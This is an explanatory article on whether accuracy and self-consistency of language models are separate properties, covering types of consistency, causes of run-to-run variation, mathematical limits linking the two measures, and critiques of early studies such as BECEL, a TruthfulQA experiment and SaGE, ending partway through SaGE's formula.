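# Are accuracy and self-consistency separate properties of language models?

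## What accuracy and self-consistency measure

A language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, continues a text one short piece (a token) at a time. Developers and buyers usually compare models by accuracy, which they measure by asking each model questions with known answers and counting how many it gets right. Self-consistency, which can be measured without an answer key, is how much one model's outputs agree with each other when someone repeats a question, rewords it or has the model check its own answer.

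Researchers disagree about how the two relate. Some hold that they are separate properties and that evaluators must measure each on its own; others find that more accurate models also give more consistent answers. If consistency rises with accuracy, work to raise test scores will improve both, and a hospital without an answer key can use agreement among a model's answers as a proxy for correctness. If it does not, a model can score higher on tests and still give two patients with the same symptoms different advice, or give both the same wrong advice. Novikova, Anderson and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency in Language Models*, identify medicine, law and finance as the fields where conflicting outputs do most harm. The risk is also greater with agents, which are models that carry out tasks by operating other software, often with no person checking each step. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues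 (2026) argue in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* that an agent that completes 90% of its tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a useful assistant but is not fit to work alone.

### Accuracy and four types of self-consistency

Accuracy is the share of questions or tasks that a model gets right. *CAT* (Cavalin, Sanctos and colleagues, 2025), a toolkit from IBM Research for multiple-choice tests, uses the standard definition, in which the model answers N questions once each and its accuracy is the number of answers that match the key divided by N. The result of a single run can depend partly on chance, so careful evaluators run the set several times and take the average.

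Self-consistency has no standard definition, but four types recur in the research. The sum 7+8 can illustrate all four. In *Benchmarking and Improving Generator-Validator Consistency of LMs*, Li, Shrivastava and colleagues (2023) noticed that ChatGPT correctly answered 15 to "what is 7+8" and then answered "False" to "7+8=15, True or False".

- Run-to-run consistency is agreement between answers to the identical prompt given several times. Example: five requests for "What is 7 + 8?" all bring 15.
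- Rewording consistency is agreement between answers to differently worded versions of the same question. Example: "What is 7 + 8?" and "Add eight to seven" both bring 15.
- Logical consistency is agreement of answers to different questions with the rules that link them. Example: a model that answers 15 also answers "no" to "Is 7 + 8 different from 15?"
- Generator-evaluator consistency is how often a model, on judging its own output, confirms that the output has the property the prompt demanded. Example: the model produces 15 as a correct answer and then marks "7 + 8 = 15" as true. ChatGPT failed this one.

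Nothing in these definitions requires the answer to be 15. A model that held to 14 throughout would pass all four.

Passing one type of consistency test does not guarantee passing another. *BECEL* (Jang, Kwon and Lukasiewicz, 2022) introduced a benchmark of 19 test cases that compares a model's predictions on ordinary test items with its predictions on altered copies. On a set of yes/no reading questions, RoBERTa-large changed its prediction on 10.2% of the paraphrased items, where the prediction should have stayed the same. On items whose meaning the researchers had reversed, where the prediction should have changed, it stayed the same 40.8% of the time. RoBERTa-large is old and small by present standards, but a consistency figure for a newer model also means little unless the reader knows which type of consistency was measured.

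Jang and colleagues also proposed a taxonomy, which later work often borrows. Semantic consistency means the same decision on texts with the same meaning, which is rewording consistency under another name. Logical consistency has four branches:

| Branch | Rule that the predictions should obey |
|---|---|
| Negational | If a statement is true, its negation is false |
| Symmetric | Swapping two inputs leaves the result unchanged, where the task allows it |
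| Transitive | If X implies Y and Y implies Z, then X implies Z |
| Additive | If two texts each get the label "positive", so does the text that joins them |

The last category, factual consistency, means that outputs do not contradict common facts or the given context. This is close to accuracy, so a model that repeats the same false claim every time still fails. The taxonomy does not include consistency between runs.

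A simple score for generator-evaluator consistency would give full marks to a model that approves everything. Li and colleagues prevented this by randomising what counts as agreement. In some tasks, they sometimes asked the model for a deliberately wrong answer, which it should then reject if it is consistent. GPT-4 averaged 75.8% across five tasks in June 2023, where guessing would earn about 50%. Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026), in *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, ran a broader set of consistency tests on ten newer models. In one test, the model rewrites a multiple-choice question so that "none of the above" becomes the right option, then answers its own version. Some models answer the original correctly and rewrite it correctly, but then don't pick "none of the above".

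Novikova and colleagues surveyed work from 2019 to 2025 and found no commonly accepted definition of consistency and no standard way to assess it. They sort the existing notions into logical ones and informal ones, such as keeping to the same moral values from case to case. Researchers define the term to suit their own work or leave it undefined. "Self-consistency" also refers to a technique that samples several answers and keeps the most common one, which is more clearly called majority voting.

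Consistency measures also differ in whether they require correct answers. Cavalin and colleagues define "response consistency" as the share of a question's variants that the model answers correctly, so a model that picks the same wrong option on every variant scores zero. On Rabanser and colleagues' "outcome consistency", an agent that fails the same task five times out of five gets the highest possible score. This difference matters for the dispute about independence because a measure that requires correctness will tend to rise with accuracy regardless of how the models behave. Two of the *BECEL* scores, transitive and additive, also depend on correctness, though to a lesser degree, because they count only cases where the model got both source items right.

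### Why the same model gives different answers

The most familiar cause of variation between runs is random sampling. At each step the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the software picks one at random according to those probabilities. Raising a setting called temperature makes unlikely tokens more likely to be chosen. At temperature zero, the software always takes the most probable token (greedy decoding). *LLM4Trust* (2026) reports experiments that ran each task five times at every setting. Lower temperatures produced more identical outputs, but accuracy showed no clear correlation with temperature across the models.

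The next cause is wording. The probabilities depend on the exact text of the prompt, so using a synonym or reordering the options shifts them, sometimes enough to change the answer. Rabanser and colleagues give the example of one customer who writes "end my plan" and another who writes "cancel my subscription". They found that models varied considerably in how well they handled such paraphrases, although most handled simulated technical faults well.

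Answers also vary when the prompt is identical and the temperature is zero, even though greedy decoding always picks the most probable token. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab in September 2025, explains why. Computers store the numbers in a model's calculations with a limited count of digits, so the result of a long addition depends on its order: (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1. A server processes requests from many users together in batches, and the size of the batch affects how the chip splits up the additions. Other users' requests therefore alter the rounding, which can change which of two almost tied tokens is picked.

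To see how much this matters, the company requested 1,000 texts about the physicist Richard Feynman from one large open model at temperature zero and got 80 different versions. All 1,000 matched for the first 102 tokens; then 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". After engineers rewrote the relevant routines so that batch size no longer affected the order of additions, all 1,000 texts were identical, but a test load took 42 seconds instead of 26. A follow-up, LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025), reduced the average slowdown from about 61% to 34%.

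Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, had already measured the effect on test scores. They ran four small models with greedy decoding under 12 combinations of chip type, number of chips and batch size. In one pair of runs, the outputs first differed at a word where one run gave "have" a probability of 46.65% and "know" 46.64%, while in the other run "know" was more probable. For a reasoning model, which writes out a long chain of steps before it answers, an early difference like this can change everything after it. One such model's accuracy on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition had a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points across the 12 set-ups. Storing numbers with more digits reduced this to zero. The 9-point figure is partly due to the competition having only 30 problems; on a larger set of mathematics problems, the same model's standard deviation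 was about 1 point.

The two accounts differ on why the order of additions changes. Yuan and colleagues attribute it to the scheduling of parallel computations on the chip. Thinking Machines rejects this because it repeated one matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a busy parallel chip and got results identical to the last bit. Its own explanation, that batch size varies, fits that test better, and batch size was one of the things Yuan and colleagues varied.

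*Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026) allows a rough comparison of all three causes on two small, now dated models. When GPT-4o mini was run at temperature zero with exact repeats, the number of distinct texts was about 24% of the number of runs. Altered prompts raised that to 57%, and at temperature 0.7 nearly every run produced a new text. For Llama 3.1 8B, the figures were 9% with exact repeats and 27% with altered prompts.

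Different texts do not always give conflicting answers. "Queens" and "New York City" can both correctly answer a question about where something is, because Queens is in New York City. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026), a study of models taking a graduate economics exam, reports that the reasoning model DeepSeek R1 was given one prompt twice and reached the same correct result by two different derivations. R1 was consistent on that prompt if we compare final answers, but inconsistent if we compare whole texts.

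That author had set the temperature to zero, which R1 accepts but ignores. Rabanser and colleagues tried to hold the temperature at zero to isolate the remaining causes, but found that other reasoning models don't offer the setting. *Semantic repeatability and reproducibility of GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash* (2026) uses 1.0, the default for both models, because that is what ordinary users get. Novikova and colleagues warn that a high temperature makes a model produce tokens it would not normally produce, which exaggerates inconsistency. Either choice is defensible, but run-to-run consistency always depends on both the model and its settings.

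### Right or wrong, stable or unstable

Suppose four models each answer "What is 7 + 8?" five times. The share of a model's answers that match its most common answer is a simple measure of its run-to-run consistency.

| Model | Five answers | Accuracy | Run-to-run consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, right and stable | 15, 15, 15, 15, 15 | 100% | 100% |
| B, right on average but unstable | 15, 14, 15, 15, 16 | 60% | 60% |
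| C, wrong and stable | 14, 14, 14, 14, 14 | 0% | 100% |
| D, wrong and unstable | 13, 16, 12, 14, 17 | 0% | 20% |

Model C is as consistent as model A and as inaccurate as model D. A user who repeats the question will immediately see that model D is unreliable, and majority voting corrects model B's errors. Neither method helps with model C, because it gives the same wrong answer each time.

Real models' total scores can vary very little between runs. *Comparing Large Language Models on Scrum Certification-Style Questions* (2026) reports results for three models that each answered a full set of project-management questions five times under several prompting methods. The standard deviations of their total scores were only 0.1 to 0.6 percentage points, but the study warns that low variability is not correctness. A steady total also does not directly show whether a model missed the same questions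 each time.

### Three meanings of "independent"

When researchers wrote in 2024 that accuracy and consistency are "independent problems", the phrase could have meant at least three things.

Calling the two properties separate could mean that neither score determines the other. The four models above show this, and Jang and colleagues make the same point with an invented test of ten yes/no items. A model gets the last two wrong. When the inputs are swapped, it gets those two right and the first two wrong. Accuracy is 80% both times, but four of the ten predictions have changed, an inconsistency of 40%. They conclude that consistency should be "an independent evaluation metric". The example proves that such a model is possible, but not that real models behave this way. A model that is right on every version and every run is an exception, because it must also be fully consistent.

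A stronger claim is that accuracy and self-consistency are uncorrelated across real models, so knowing which of two models is more accurate doesn't help predict which is more consistent. Establishing this requires measurements on many models, not invented examples, and the result may differ by type of consistency.

There is also a practical claim that anyone who measures one score still needs to measure the other. This can be true even when the two are clearly correlated. If the correlation across models is 0.8, which is high, accuracy accounts for 64% of the variance in consistency (0.8 squared) and leaves 36% unexplained. A buyer choosing among models with nearly equal accuracy gets almost no help from the correlation. Cavalin and colleagues explicitly recommend evaluating both dimensions independently while studying how they depend on each other. Rabanser and colleagues call reliability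 "independent of raw capability" and still find that reasoning models are generally more reliable. These statements are compatible if "independent" means that each property has to be measured separately.

The correlation between accuracy and consistency can also be measured either across models or across questions. Across models, it shows whether more consistent models are more accurate, which matters to someone choosing a model. Across questions, it shows whether one model tends to be right on the questions it answers consistently, which matters to someone deciding whether to believe a particular answer. *The Consistency Hypothesis in Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Models* (2025) illustrates the second kind with 30 sampled answers to each of four questions, where the correct answers tended to be close together and the wrong ones scattered. Mancoridis and Hitzig found a pattern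 only across models. In their medical test, models with higher generator-evaluator consistency reproduced more of the mistakes that physicians had confirmed, but within any one model, consistency on a medical concept did not predict where the mistakes would fall.

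## How far accuracy limits consistency

Suppose two models each answer the same ten questions many times, and both are right 90% of the time. One gets the same nine questions right and the tenth wrong on every run. The other has a 10% chance of being wrong each time it answers any question. Rabanser and colleagues use the same contrast to argue for measuring reliability separately from accuracy, since developers can find a fixed set of failures and put safeguards around it, but can't do this when the failures change from run to run.

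The two models also mark the most and the least run-to-run consistency that a model with 90% accuracy can have.

### The chance that two runs agree

Let p be the success rate on one question, meaning the probability that the model gets it right on a single run. Accuracy, A, is the mean of p over all the questions. Assume that the result of one run does not affect the next. Two runs are then both right with probability p² and both wrong with probability (1 − p)², so the chance that they agree on being right or wrong is

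p² + (1 − p)² = 1 − 2p(1 − p)

The agreement for the whole test, C, is the mean of this over all questions. The mean of p(1 − p) is A minus the mean of p². The mean of p² is A² + Var(p), where Var(p) is the variance of p, a measure of how much the success rate differs from question to question. Putting these together gives

C = 1 − 2A(1 − A) + 2Var(p)

The scattered-error model has the same success rate on every question, so its variance is 0. Its C is 0.82, so two of its runs will disagree on 18% of questions on average. The fixed-error model has a variance of 0.09 and a C of 1.

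A model with accuracy A must have a consistency C between 1 − 2A(1 − A) and 1. The lower limit holds because the variance of p across questions cannot be negative. The upper limit holds because p² is never larger than p, so the variance cannot exceed A(1 − A). The variance reaches that maximum only when the model answers each question either always correctly or always incorrectly. C can therefore range from 0.50 to 1 at 50% accuracy, from 0.82 to 1 at 90%, and from 0.98 to 1 at 99%.

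Accuracy and consistency therefore cannot be strictly independent among models near the top of the accuracy scale, unless every model in the group has a C above 0.98. If they were independent, knowing a model's accuracy would tell us nothing about its C. Yet a C of 0.7 is possible for a model that is right half the time but not for one that is right 99% of the time. In the middle of the scale, accuracy limits C very little. C is never below 0.5, so a model that is 50% accurate can have any possible C.

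The limit on consistency tightens well before accuracy reaches 100%. By 90%, the range open to C has shrunk from 0.50 to 0.18. Rabanser and colleagues accept that a perfectly accurate model must be consistent, but they go a little too far in calling the point "practically vacuous" because current agents are far from perfect. Their own outcome-consistency score equals 2C − 1, so accuracy limits it too. Still, at 90% accuracy, an agent's results could never change or could change on nearly a fifth of its tasks, a difference most users would notice.

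The lower limit on C is the same at 10% accuracy as at 90%, because two wrong results also count as agreement. The limit falls as accuracy rises from 0 to 50%, then rises again up to 100%. C can therefore fall as accuracy rises in a study of weak models but increase with accuracy in a study of strong ones, even if the models' errors are spread over the questions in the same way.

### The clustering index

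To compare models of different accuracy, it helps to ask how far the variance of p has gone towards its maximum. The clustering index, ρ, is that fraction:

ρ = Var(p) / (A(1 − A)), which gives C = 1 − 2A(1 − A)(1 − ρ)

ρ is 0 for the scattered-error model and 1 for the fixed-error model. At any accuracy strictly between 0 and 100%, it can take any value from 0 to 1. For example, a model has 90% accuracy and ρ = 0.3 if, on 30% of the questions, it always gets the same nine-tenths right and the other tenth wrong, and on each of the remaining questions it has a 90% chance of being right each time. The same construction works for any other pair of values, so ρ is the part of run-to-run consistency that accuracy does not determine.

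ρ is the intraclass correlation, and it is also the result of the usual correction for chance agreement. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) points out that several well-known agreement scores, including Cohen's kappa, divide the agreement beyond chance by the maximum possible agreement beyond chance. For two runs of one model, agreement by chance is 1 − 2A(1 − A), and the formula reduces to ρ. *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (2025) explains that the correction is needed because accurate classifiers will agree more often than inaccurate ones on accuracy alone. The corrected score is undefined when both classifiers are perfect, because it becomes zero divided by zero. ρ is likewise undefined at 100% accuracy, where there are no errors to cluster.

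C and ρ can rank the same two models in opposite orders. In *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025) ran models with web search 64 times on each question of GAIA, a test for general-purpose assistants. On its 26 hardest questions, GPT-4o was right 6.6% of the time with a ρ of 0.30, and GPT-5 was right 44.2% of the time with a ρ of 0.63. They conclude that GPT-5 is more consistent. But those figures imply a C of about 0.91 for GPT-4o and 0.81 for GPT-5. GPT-4o's result changes less often between runs because it nearly always fails. Both descriptions are correct, but C is better for predicting whether a second run will end like the first, and ρ is better for comparing consistency between models whose accuracy differs a lot.

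Real models rarely come close to the scattered-error case. Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, gave 16 models 99 recent LeetCode programming problems and ran each problem five times with each of two prompts. With the more detailed prompt, ρ ranged from 0.59 to 0.95, and the median was 0.74 excluding two models with irregular settings. On average, a model passed all five runs or failed all five on 79.7% of the problems. Sediqin, Dalmia and colleagues (2026), in *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation*, report a similar ρ of 0.78 for an agent on professional tasks.

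Two models in the programming results had nearly the same accuracy but differed in consistency. Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 53.3% of the problems and Gemini 2.5 Flash solved 54.1%, but ρ was 0.83 for the first and 0.65 for the second. Two runs of Claude Sonnet 4.5 would disagree on about 8% of problems, and two runs of Gemini 2.5 Flash on about 17%.

Although ρ is free to take any value, the per-model figures from Zhou and colleagues give a correlation of about −0.8 between accuracy and ρ across the 16 models, so the more accurate models tended to have less clustered errors. The correlation between accuracy and C is only about −0.4, which could easily be chance with so few models. The correlation with ρ is probably stronger because weak models fail many of these problems every time, while strong models sometimes solve many of the problems they fail on other attempts. These figures come from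 one set of problems, with each model run at a single temperature (0.3 for most), and the pattern may not hold elsewhere.

The index also depends on the questions. A test of very easy and very hard questions produces a high ρ for almost any model, and Zhou and colleagues think their problems are partly of this kind. Mustahsan and colleagues warn that a low ρ can mean either an erratic agent or tasks that are about equally difficult. For GPT-5 with web search, they measured a ρ of 0.75 on 50 GAIA questions and 0.50 on 50 questions from FRAMES, a test of finding and combining information from several documents. Comparing two models' ρ makes sense only if both answered the same questions.

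Temperature also affects consistency. As it approaches zero, most success rates move to 0 or 1 and ρ approaches 1, whatever the accuracy. Mustahsan and colleagues call consistency "a tunable property independent of accuracy" and suggest that better prompts or tools could raise it without changing accuracy, but they did not test this.

### The chance that every run succeeds

C counts two failures on the same question as consistent. Someone who needs an agent to book flights correctly every day will care more about pass^k, the chance that all of k runs succeed, which *τ-bench* (2024) introduced for customer service agents. If a model succeeds on a question with probability p, its pass^k on that question is p^k, and its score on the test is the mean of p^k over all questions.

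Since p lies between 0 and 1, p^k is never larger than p, so pass^k cannot exceed A. The two are equal only if the model gets each question either always right or always wrong. A mean of k-th powers is never smaller than the k-th power of the mean, so pass^k is at least A^k, with equality when all questions have the same success rate. At 90% accuracy, the chance of five successes in a row can be anywhere from 59% to 90%.

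| Model, all with 90% accuracy on ten questions | C | ρ | pass^5 | pass^20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed-error: nine always right, one always wrong | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Scattered-error: each right 90% of the time | 0.82 | 0.00 | 0.59 | 0.12 |
| Eight always right, two right half the time | 0.90 | 0.44 | 0.81 | 0.80 |
| Nine right 96.7% of the time, one right 30% of the time | 0.90 | 0.44 | 0.76 | 0.46 |

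The last two models have the same accuracy, C and ρ, yet over 20 runs one succeeds every time on 80% of the questions and the other on 46%. Accuracy and ρ together determine pass^2, which is A² + ρA(1 − A), but for larger k, pass^k depends on the full distribution of success rates across questions. A model with a small chance of failure on nearly every question will usually succeed in both of two runs on a given question, but will often fail at least once in twenty.

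Calculating pass^k from a model's overall accuracy, as A^k, assumes the worst case. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) warns against this and recommends calculating pass^k for each task before averaging. In the programming study, GPT-4.1 passed 59.6% of single runs. Raising that to the fifth power predicts that it would pass all five runs on 7.5% of the problems, but it did so on 47.5%.

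High clustering can be a disadvantage when a person or program can check the results and needs only one to be good. The relevant score is then pass@k, the chance that at least one of k runs succeeds. With five attempts per question, the scattered-error model will almost certainly solve all ten, while the fixed-error model will never solve the tenth.

### When wrong answers differ

So far, two answers have counted as agreeing if both were right or both were wrong. By that standard, model D from the earlier 7 + 8 example is perfectly consistent, because all five of its answers were wrong, even though no two were the same.

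If each question has one right answer, two runs that are both right must give the same answer, and both are right with probability p². The probability that both runs are wrong and give the same answer is (1 − p)² if the model always picks the same wrong option, and (1 − p)²/(m − 1) if its errors spread evenly over the wrong options of a question with m options. *Great Models Think Alike* uses the same 1/(m − 1) to estimate how often two different models would pick the same wrong option by chance. Agreement between answers is therefore at most C, and for the whole test it is at least A² + (1 − A)²/(m − 1).

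| Accuracy | Lowest possible agreement on right or wrong | Lowest possible agreement between answers, four options | Lowest possible agreement between answers, unlimited wrong options |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.82 | 0.28 | 0.01 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.25 |
| 90% | 0.82 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| 99% | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.98 |

The choice of measure hardly affects the limit for accurate models, because they make few errors that could match or differ, but it matters a great deal for inaccurate ones. Agreement is no longer guaranteed at the bottom of the scale, and with four options the lower limit rises with accuracy from 25% upwards. The upper limit remains 1 at every accuracy, because a model can repeat any set of wrong answers.

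Some systems come very close to that upper limit. *Benchmarking decision models against generative large language models on medical multiple-choice questions* (2026) ran 13 models three times each. Luna Decisions, which returns a probability for each of the four options, was 89.08% accurate in every run and chose the same option all three times on each of the 1,271 questions with valid results, so it fits the fixed-error model almost exactly. Another system, JEV, was right about 88% of the time and chose the same option all three times on 98.11% of questions. If its errors had been scattered, its three answers would have been all correct or all incorrect on only about 69% of questions.

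*Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) separates errors that repeat from errors that vary. It takes each question that a model gets wrong with greedy decoding and samples 15 more answers at a temperature of 0.5. If all 15 mean the same as the original wrong answer, the error counts as consistent. This test is strict, since an error that repeats in only 14 of the 15 samples counts as inconsistent. The inconsistent group also combines questions where the model wavers between the right answer and a wrong one with questions where it gives a new wrong answer each time.

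### Where these limits do not apply

The limits on C assume that the prompt stays the same and that the runs are independent. If a service stored its first answer and returned it to everyone who asked the same question, its runs would not be independent. Zhou and colleagues note that they could not check for this.

The lower limit on agreement between repeats of one prompt does not apply when the prompt changes. Jang and colleagues' hypothetical model scored 80% both before and after its inputs were swapped, but its agreement was only 0.60, below the limit of 0.68 for identical prompts at that accuracy. This is possible because the swap moved the errors to different items, whereas repeats of one prompt can differ only by chance. A looser limit still holds if each question has one right answer. Two different answers cannot both be right, so every disagreement involves at least one error. With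 accuracy A on both versions, the answers can differ on at most 2(1 − A) of the questions, which is 40% at 80% accuracy, as in the example, and 2% at 99%. Very accurate models must therefore also be highly consistent across rewordings, provided they are as accurate on the reworded questions as on the originals.

When a question has several right answers, a perfectly accurate model can still give different answers. For example, two working programs for the same task may share almost no lines. If the scorer accepts both programs, the limits on C still hold, but the limits on agreement between answers do not. With free text, agreement depends on how the evaluator decides whether two texts mean the same thing. A contested moral question may have no accepted answer key, and without one there is no A from which to calculate a limit, although a model can still contradict itself.

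Consistency may also be the wrong goal. Rabanser and colleagues give the example of a brainstorming tool, which would be of little use if it produced the same ideas every time.

### Why a few runs make models look too consistent

Evaluators can only estimate p from a limited number of runs, and putting that estimate into the formulas makes a model look more consistent than it is.

Suppose a model gets a question right on four runs out of five. The five runs form ten pairs, and in six of them both runs are right, so the observed agreement is 0.60. Putting 4/5 into p² + (1 − p)² gives 0.68, which is too high because the formula in effect also counts each run as agreeing with itself.

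Over a long test with R runs per question, this overstates C by (1 − C)/R on average. The same mistake with the variance overstates ρ by (1 − ρ)/R. The scattered-error model has a true C of 0.82 and a true ρ of 0, but it would appear to have a C of 0.86 and a ρ of 0.20 after five runs, and a C of 0.91 and a ρ of 0.50 after two. After a single run, every model would appear perfectly consistent. The error is largest for the least consistent models, so it also makes models look more alike than they are.

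Mustahsan and colleagues calculate the variance between questions from each question's raw average without subtracting the run-to-run noise, which biases their estimate of ρ upward. For GPT-4o on the hardest GAIA questions, the estimate fell steadily from 0.43 with two runs to 0.30 with 64. For GPT-5 on the easiest questions, where ρ is high, it fell only from 0.80 to 0.77. Rabanser and colleagues' consistency score also uses an uncorrected variance, so it has the same upward bias.

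The correction for C is to count only pairs of different runs, or equivalently to multiply each estimated p(1 − p) by R/(R − 1). For ρ, it is to subtract the expected noise from the variance between questions, as Zhou and colleagues do. Both corrections need at least two runs per question.

For pass^k, *τ-bench* uses a corrected estimate that counts the groups of k different runs in which every run succeeded. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026), a benchmark of 507 business tasks with 20 runs each, reports the uncorrected version. It does so because the corrected estimate is zero for any task with fewer than k successes, which makes it hard to tell models apart on difficult tasks. But in the uncorrected version, a task the agent completes in 19 of 20 runs adds 0.36 to the total for pass^20 instead of 0. This version may be acceptable for ranking models, but it overstates how often an agent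 would succeed in all 20 runs.

The bias-corrected estimate can still be imprecise. With five runs on 99 problems, Zhou and colleagues' corrected ρ for Gemini 3.1 Pro was 0.66, with a 95% interval from 0.47 to 0.81. This model had the highest accuracy in the study, 86.7%, so there were few failures to show whether they clustered. A model with 99% accuracy would fail about one question per run on a 100-question test, which is too few to estimate ρ with any confidence.

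## The early experiments behind the claim of independence

A moderately accurate model can mathematically be either consistent or inconsistent, so only measurements can show whether accuracy and consistency are correlated in practice. Researchers began taking these measurements between 2021 and 2024, on models that newer ones have since replaced. Two of the early papers concluded that the two properties are independent. Neither paper tested enough models to establish this, and some of their figures suggest a correlation, positive in one paper and negative in the other.

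### Accurate models that failed consistency tests

A year before they introduced *BECEL*, Jang, Kwon and Lukasiewicz tested nine models in *Accurate, yet inconsistent?* (2021). The tasks asked for a judgement about two sentences, such as whether one follows from the other. Each sentence had a tag such as "Premise:" or "Hypothesis:", so the researchers could swap the order without changing the meaning. They counted how often a model kept its original prediction after the swap. Five human annotators did the same tasks.

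| | Accuracy, does one sentence follow from the other? (MNLI) | Same prediction after the swap | Accuracy, does the sentence answer the question? (QNLI) | Same prediction after the swap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-large | 90.0% | 64.3% | 94.1% | 81.8% |
| Electra-large | 90.7% | 63.3% | 94.7% | 55.4% |
| GPT-2 large | 85.9% | 56.8% | 91.4% | 52.7% |
| Human annotators | 77.3% | 96.0% | 85.5% | 98.3% |

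On four of the five English tasks, the annotators were less accurate than all nine models, yet they changed no more than about 8% of their answers on any task after a swap. The human figures are rough, since each annotator saw only 30 items. The models were probably more accurate because they had been trained on thousands of items labelled in the same way.

The models in these experiments were accurate only in the format they had been trained on, which testing in that format alone did not reveal. The results therefore don't show that a model can be equally accurate on both versions and still contradict itself. RoBERTa-large changed 35.7% of its predictions on MNLI but was wrong on only 10.0% of the original items. When a prediction changes, at least one of the two answers is wrong, so if both figures cover the same items, the model's accuracy after the swap was at most 74.3%. For Electra-large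 on QNLI, the same calculation gives at most 60.7%, on a task where guessing gets about 50% right.

When the researchers replaced the colon after each tag with brackets, most models kept over 90% of their predictions, but T5-large, which was 87.7% accurate at recognising paraphrases, kept none. It had been trained only on inputs with colons, and when given brackets it produced fragments of text instead of a label.

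In Jang and colleagues' results, accuracy and consistency are positively correlated on some tasks and negatively correlated on others, and they did not claim that the two are uncorrelated. Across the nine models, the correlation between accuracy and consistency after a swap is about 0.8 on MNLI, 0.6 on a set of question pairs from Quora and 0.5 on QNLI. It is about −0.2 and −0.3 on the two tasks with the least training data, which some models had hardly learned. On one of these tasks, Electra-small labelled every pair "equivalent", which made it 68.4% accurate and 100% consistent.

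The researchers also trained some models on paraphrase recognition alongside the main task, and consistency after a swap rose by 13% on average. Accuracy did not always increase as well. On MNLI, GPT-2 base's consistency rose from 44.0% to 54.1%, while its accuracy fell from 80.4% to 77.3%. On the smallest task, RoBERTa-base improved in both consistency and accuracy.

### Weak correlations on TruthfulQA

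Chatbots mostly write free text rather than choose labels, so Raj, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *Semantic Consistency for Assuring Reliability of Large Language Models*, tested whether models' written answers stayed consistent when questions were reworded. They used TruthfulQA, a set of questions that people often get wrong because of common misconceptions. A language model reworded each question in four ways, eight models answered the versions, and a separate program judged whether each pair of answers meant the same. They used two automatic scores as proxies for accuracy: ROUGE-1, which counts shared words, and BLEURT, a model trained to rate how well one text matches another.

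The claim that consistency and accuracy are "independent properties" is based on correlations in the outputs of a single model, OpenAI's text-davinci-003. The correlations therefore describe the association across questions, not across models.

Even within that one model, the correlations are not all weak. The accuracy score BLEURT had a correlation of 0.44 with the consistency measure that best matched human judgement, and 0.41 with ROUGE-1, another accuracy score. Since the two accuracy scores agree so loosely, a weak correlation between either of them and consistency may only reflect how poorly they measure accuracy.

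In the full results for all eight models, consistency correlates negatively with both BLEURT (about −0.77) and ROUGE-1 (about −0.47). This is probably a quirk of the benchmark, TruthfulQA, and its scoring. The smallest model, OPT-125M, got a BLEURT score of 48.3, while text-davinci-003, the most consistent of the eight, got 43.9, so BLEURT scores on this benchmark are a doubtful guide to which model knows more. Raj and colleagues note that earlier work had also found larger models doing worse on TruthfulQA.

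The same paper introduced Ask-to-Choose, a prompting method that gives a model several of its own earlier answers and has it pick the most correct one. The abstract reports gains in both accuracy and consistency, but the models that became more accurate were mostly not the ones that became more consistent.

| Model | Accuracy (BLEURT), before and after | Pairs of answers with the same meaning, before and after |
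|---|---|---|
| text-davinci-003 | 43.9 → 45.5 | 53.9% → 88.9% |
| Flan-T5 XL | 38.0 → 40.7 | 43.6% → 77.5% |
| Llama 2-13B | 46.9 → 60.8 | 20.7% → 18.0% |
| StableVicuna-13B | 43.1 → 63.4 | 38.5% → 15.6% |
| OPT-6.7B | 42.6 → 50.0 | 24.4% → 9.2% |

Consistency rose sharply only in the two models whose developers had trained them to follow written instructions, and their accuracy barely changed. StableVicuna-13B gained the most accuracy and lost more than half of its consistency. These results are better evidence than the correlations that accuracy and consistency can change separately, but they have problems too. A model that chooses from the same short list every time will give matching answers more often for that reason alone. Some models also didn't choose from the list. When asked for the spiciest part of a chili pepper, Llama 2-13B instead wrote a muddled passage about the chemicals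 that make peppers hot. When a model responds this way, a higher BLEURT score may not mean that more answers were right.

### How SaGE scores consistency

The best-known form of the claim, that accuracy and consistency are "independent problems", comes from Bonagiri, Vennam and colleagues (2024), in *SaGE*. Their main subject was moral questions, which often have no agreed answer, so they wanted a score that needs no answer key. They took 10,000 moral questions and tested 11 models in five steps:

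1. Vicuna-13B, an open model, rewords each question in five ways, and a filter removes poor paraphrases.
2. The model under test answers each version.
3. A language model turns each question and its answer into a "rule of thumb", a short general judgement about right and wrong behaviour.
4. Another program converts each rule into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together.
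5. A formula combines the similarities between the rules into one score, called Semantic Graph Entropy or SaGE. A higher score is meant to indicate more consistency.

The third step is meant to remove differences in wording and keep the principle behind an answer, but it can also add content. In an example from the prompt for this step, the question is when it is worth fighting a losing battle, and the answer is that it never is. The rule of thumb is "Cowardice saves you from fights you cannot win," although the answer doesn't mention cowardice. Bonagiri and colleagues acknowledge that the model writing the rules may itself be inconsistent, which would add to the measured inconsistency.

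The formula begins by giving each of the n rules a weight, pᵢ, which is its share of all the similarity in the set. If λ is the average similarity between two rules, the preprint of March 2024 then gives

I = λ Σ pᵢ log pᵢ

SaGE = 1 − I / log n

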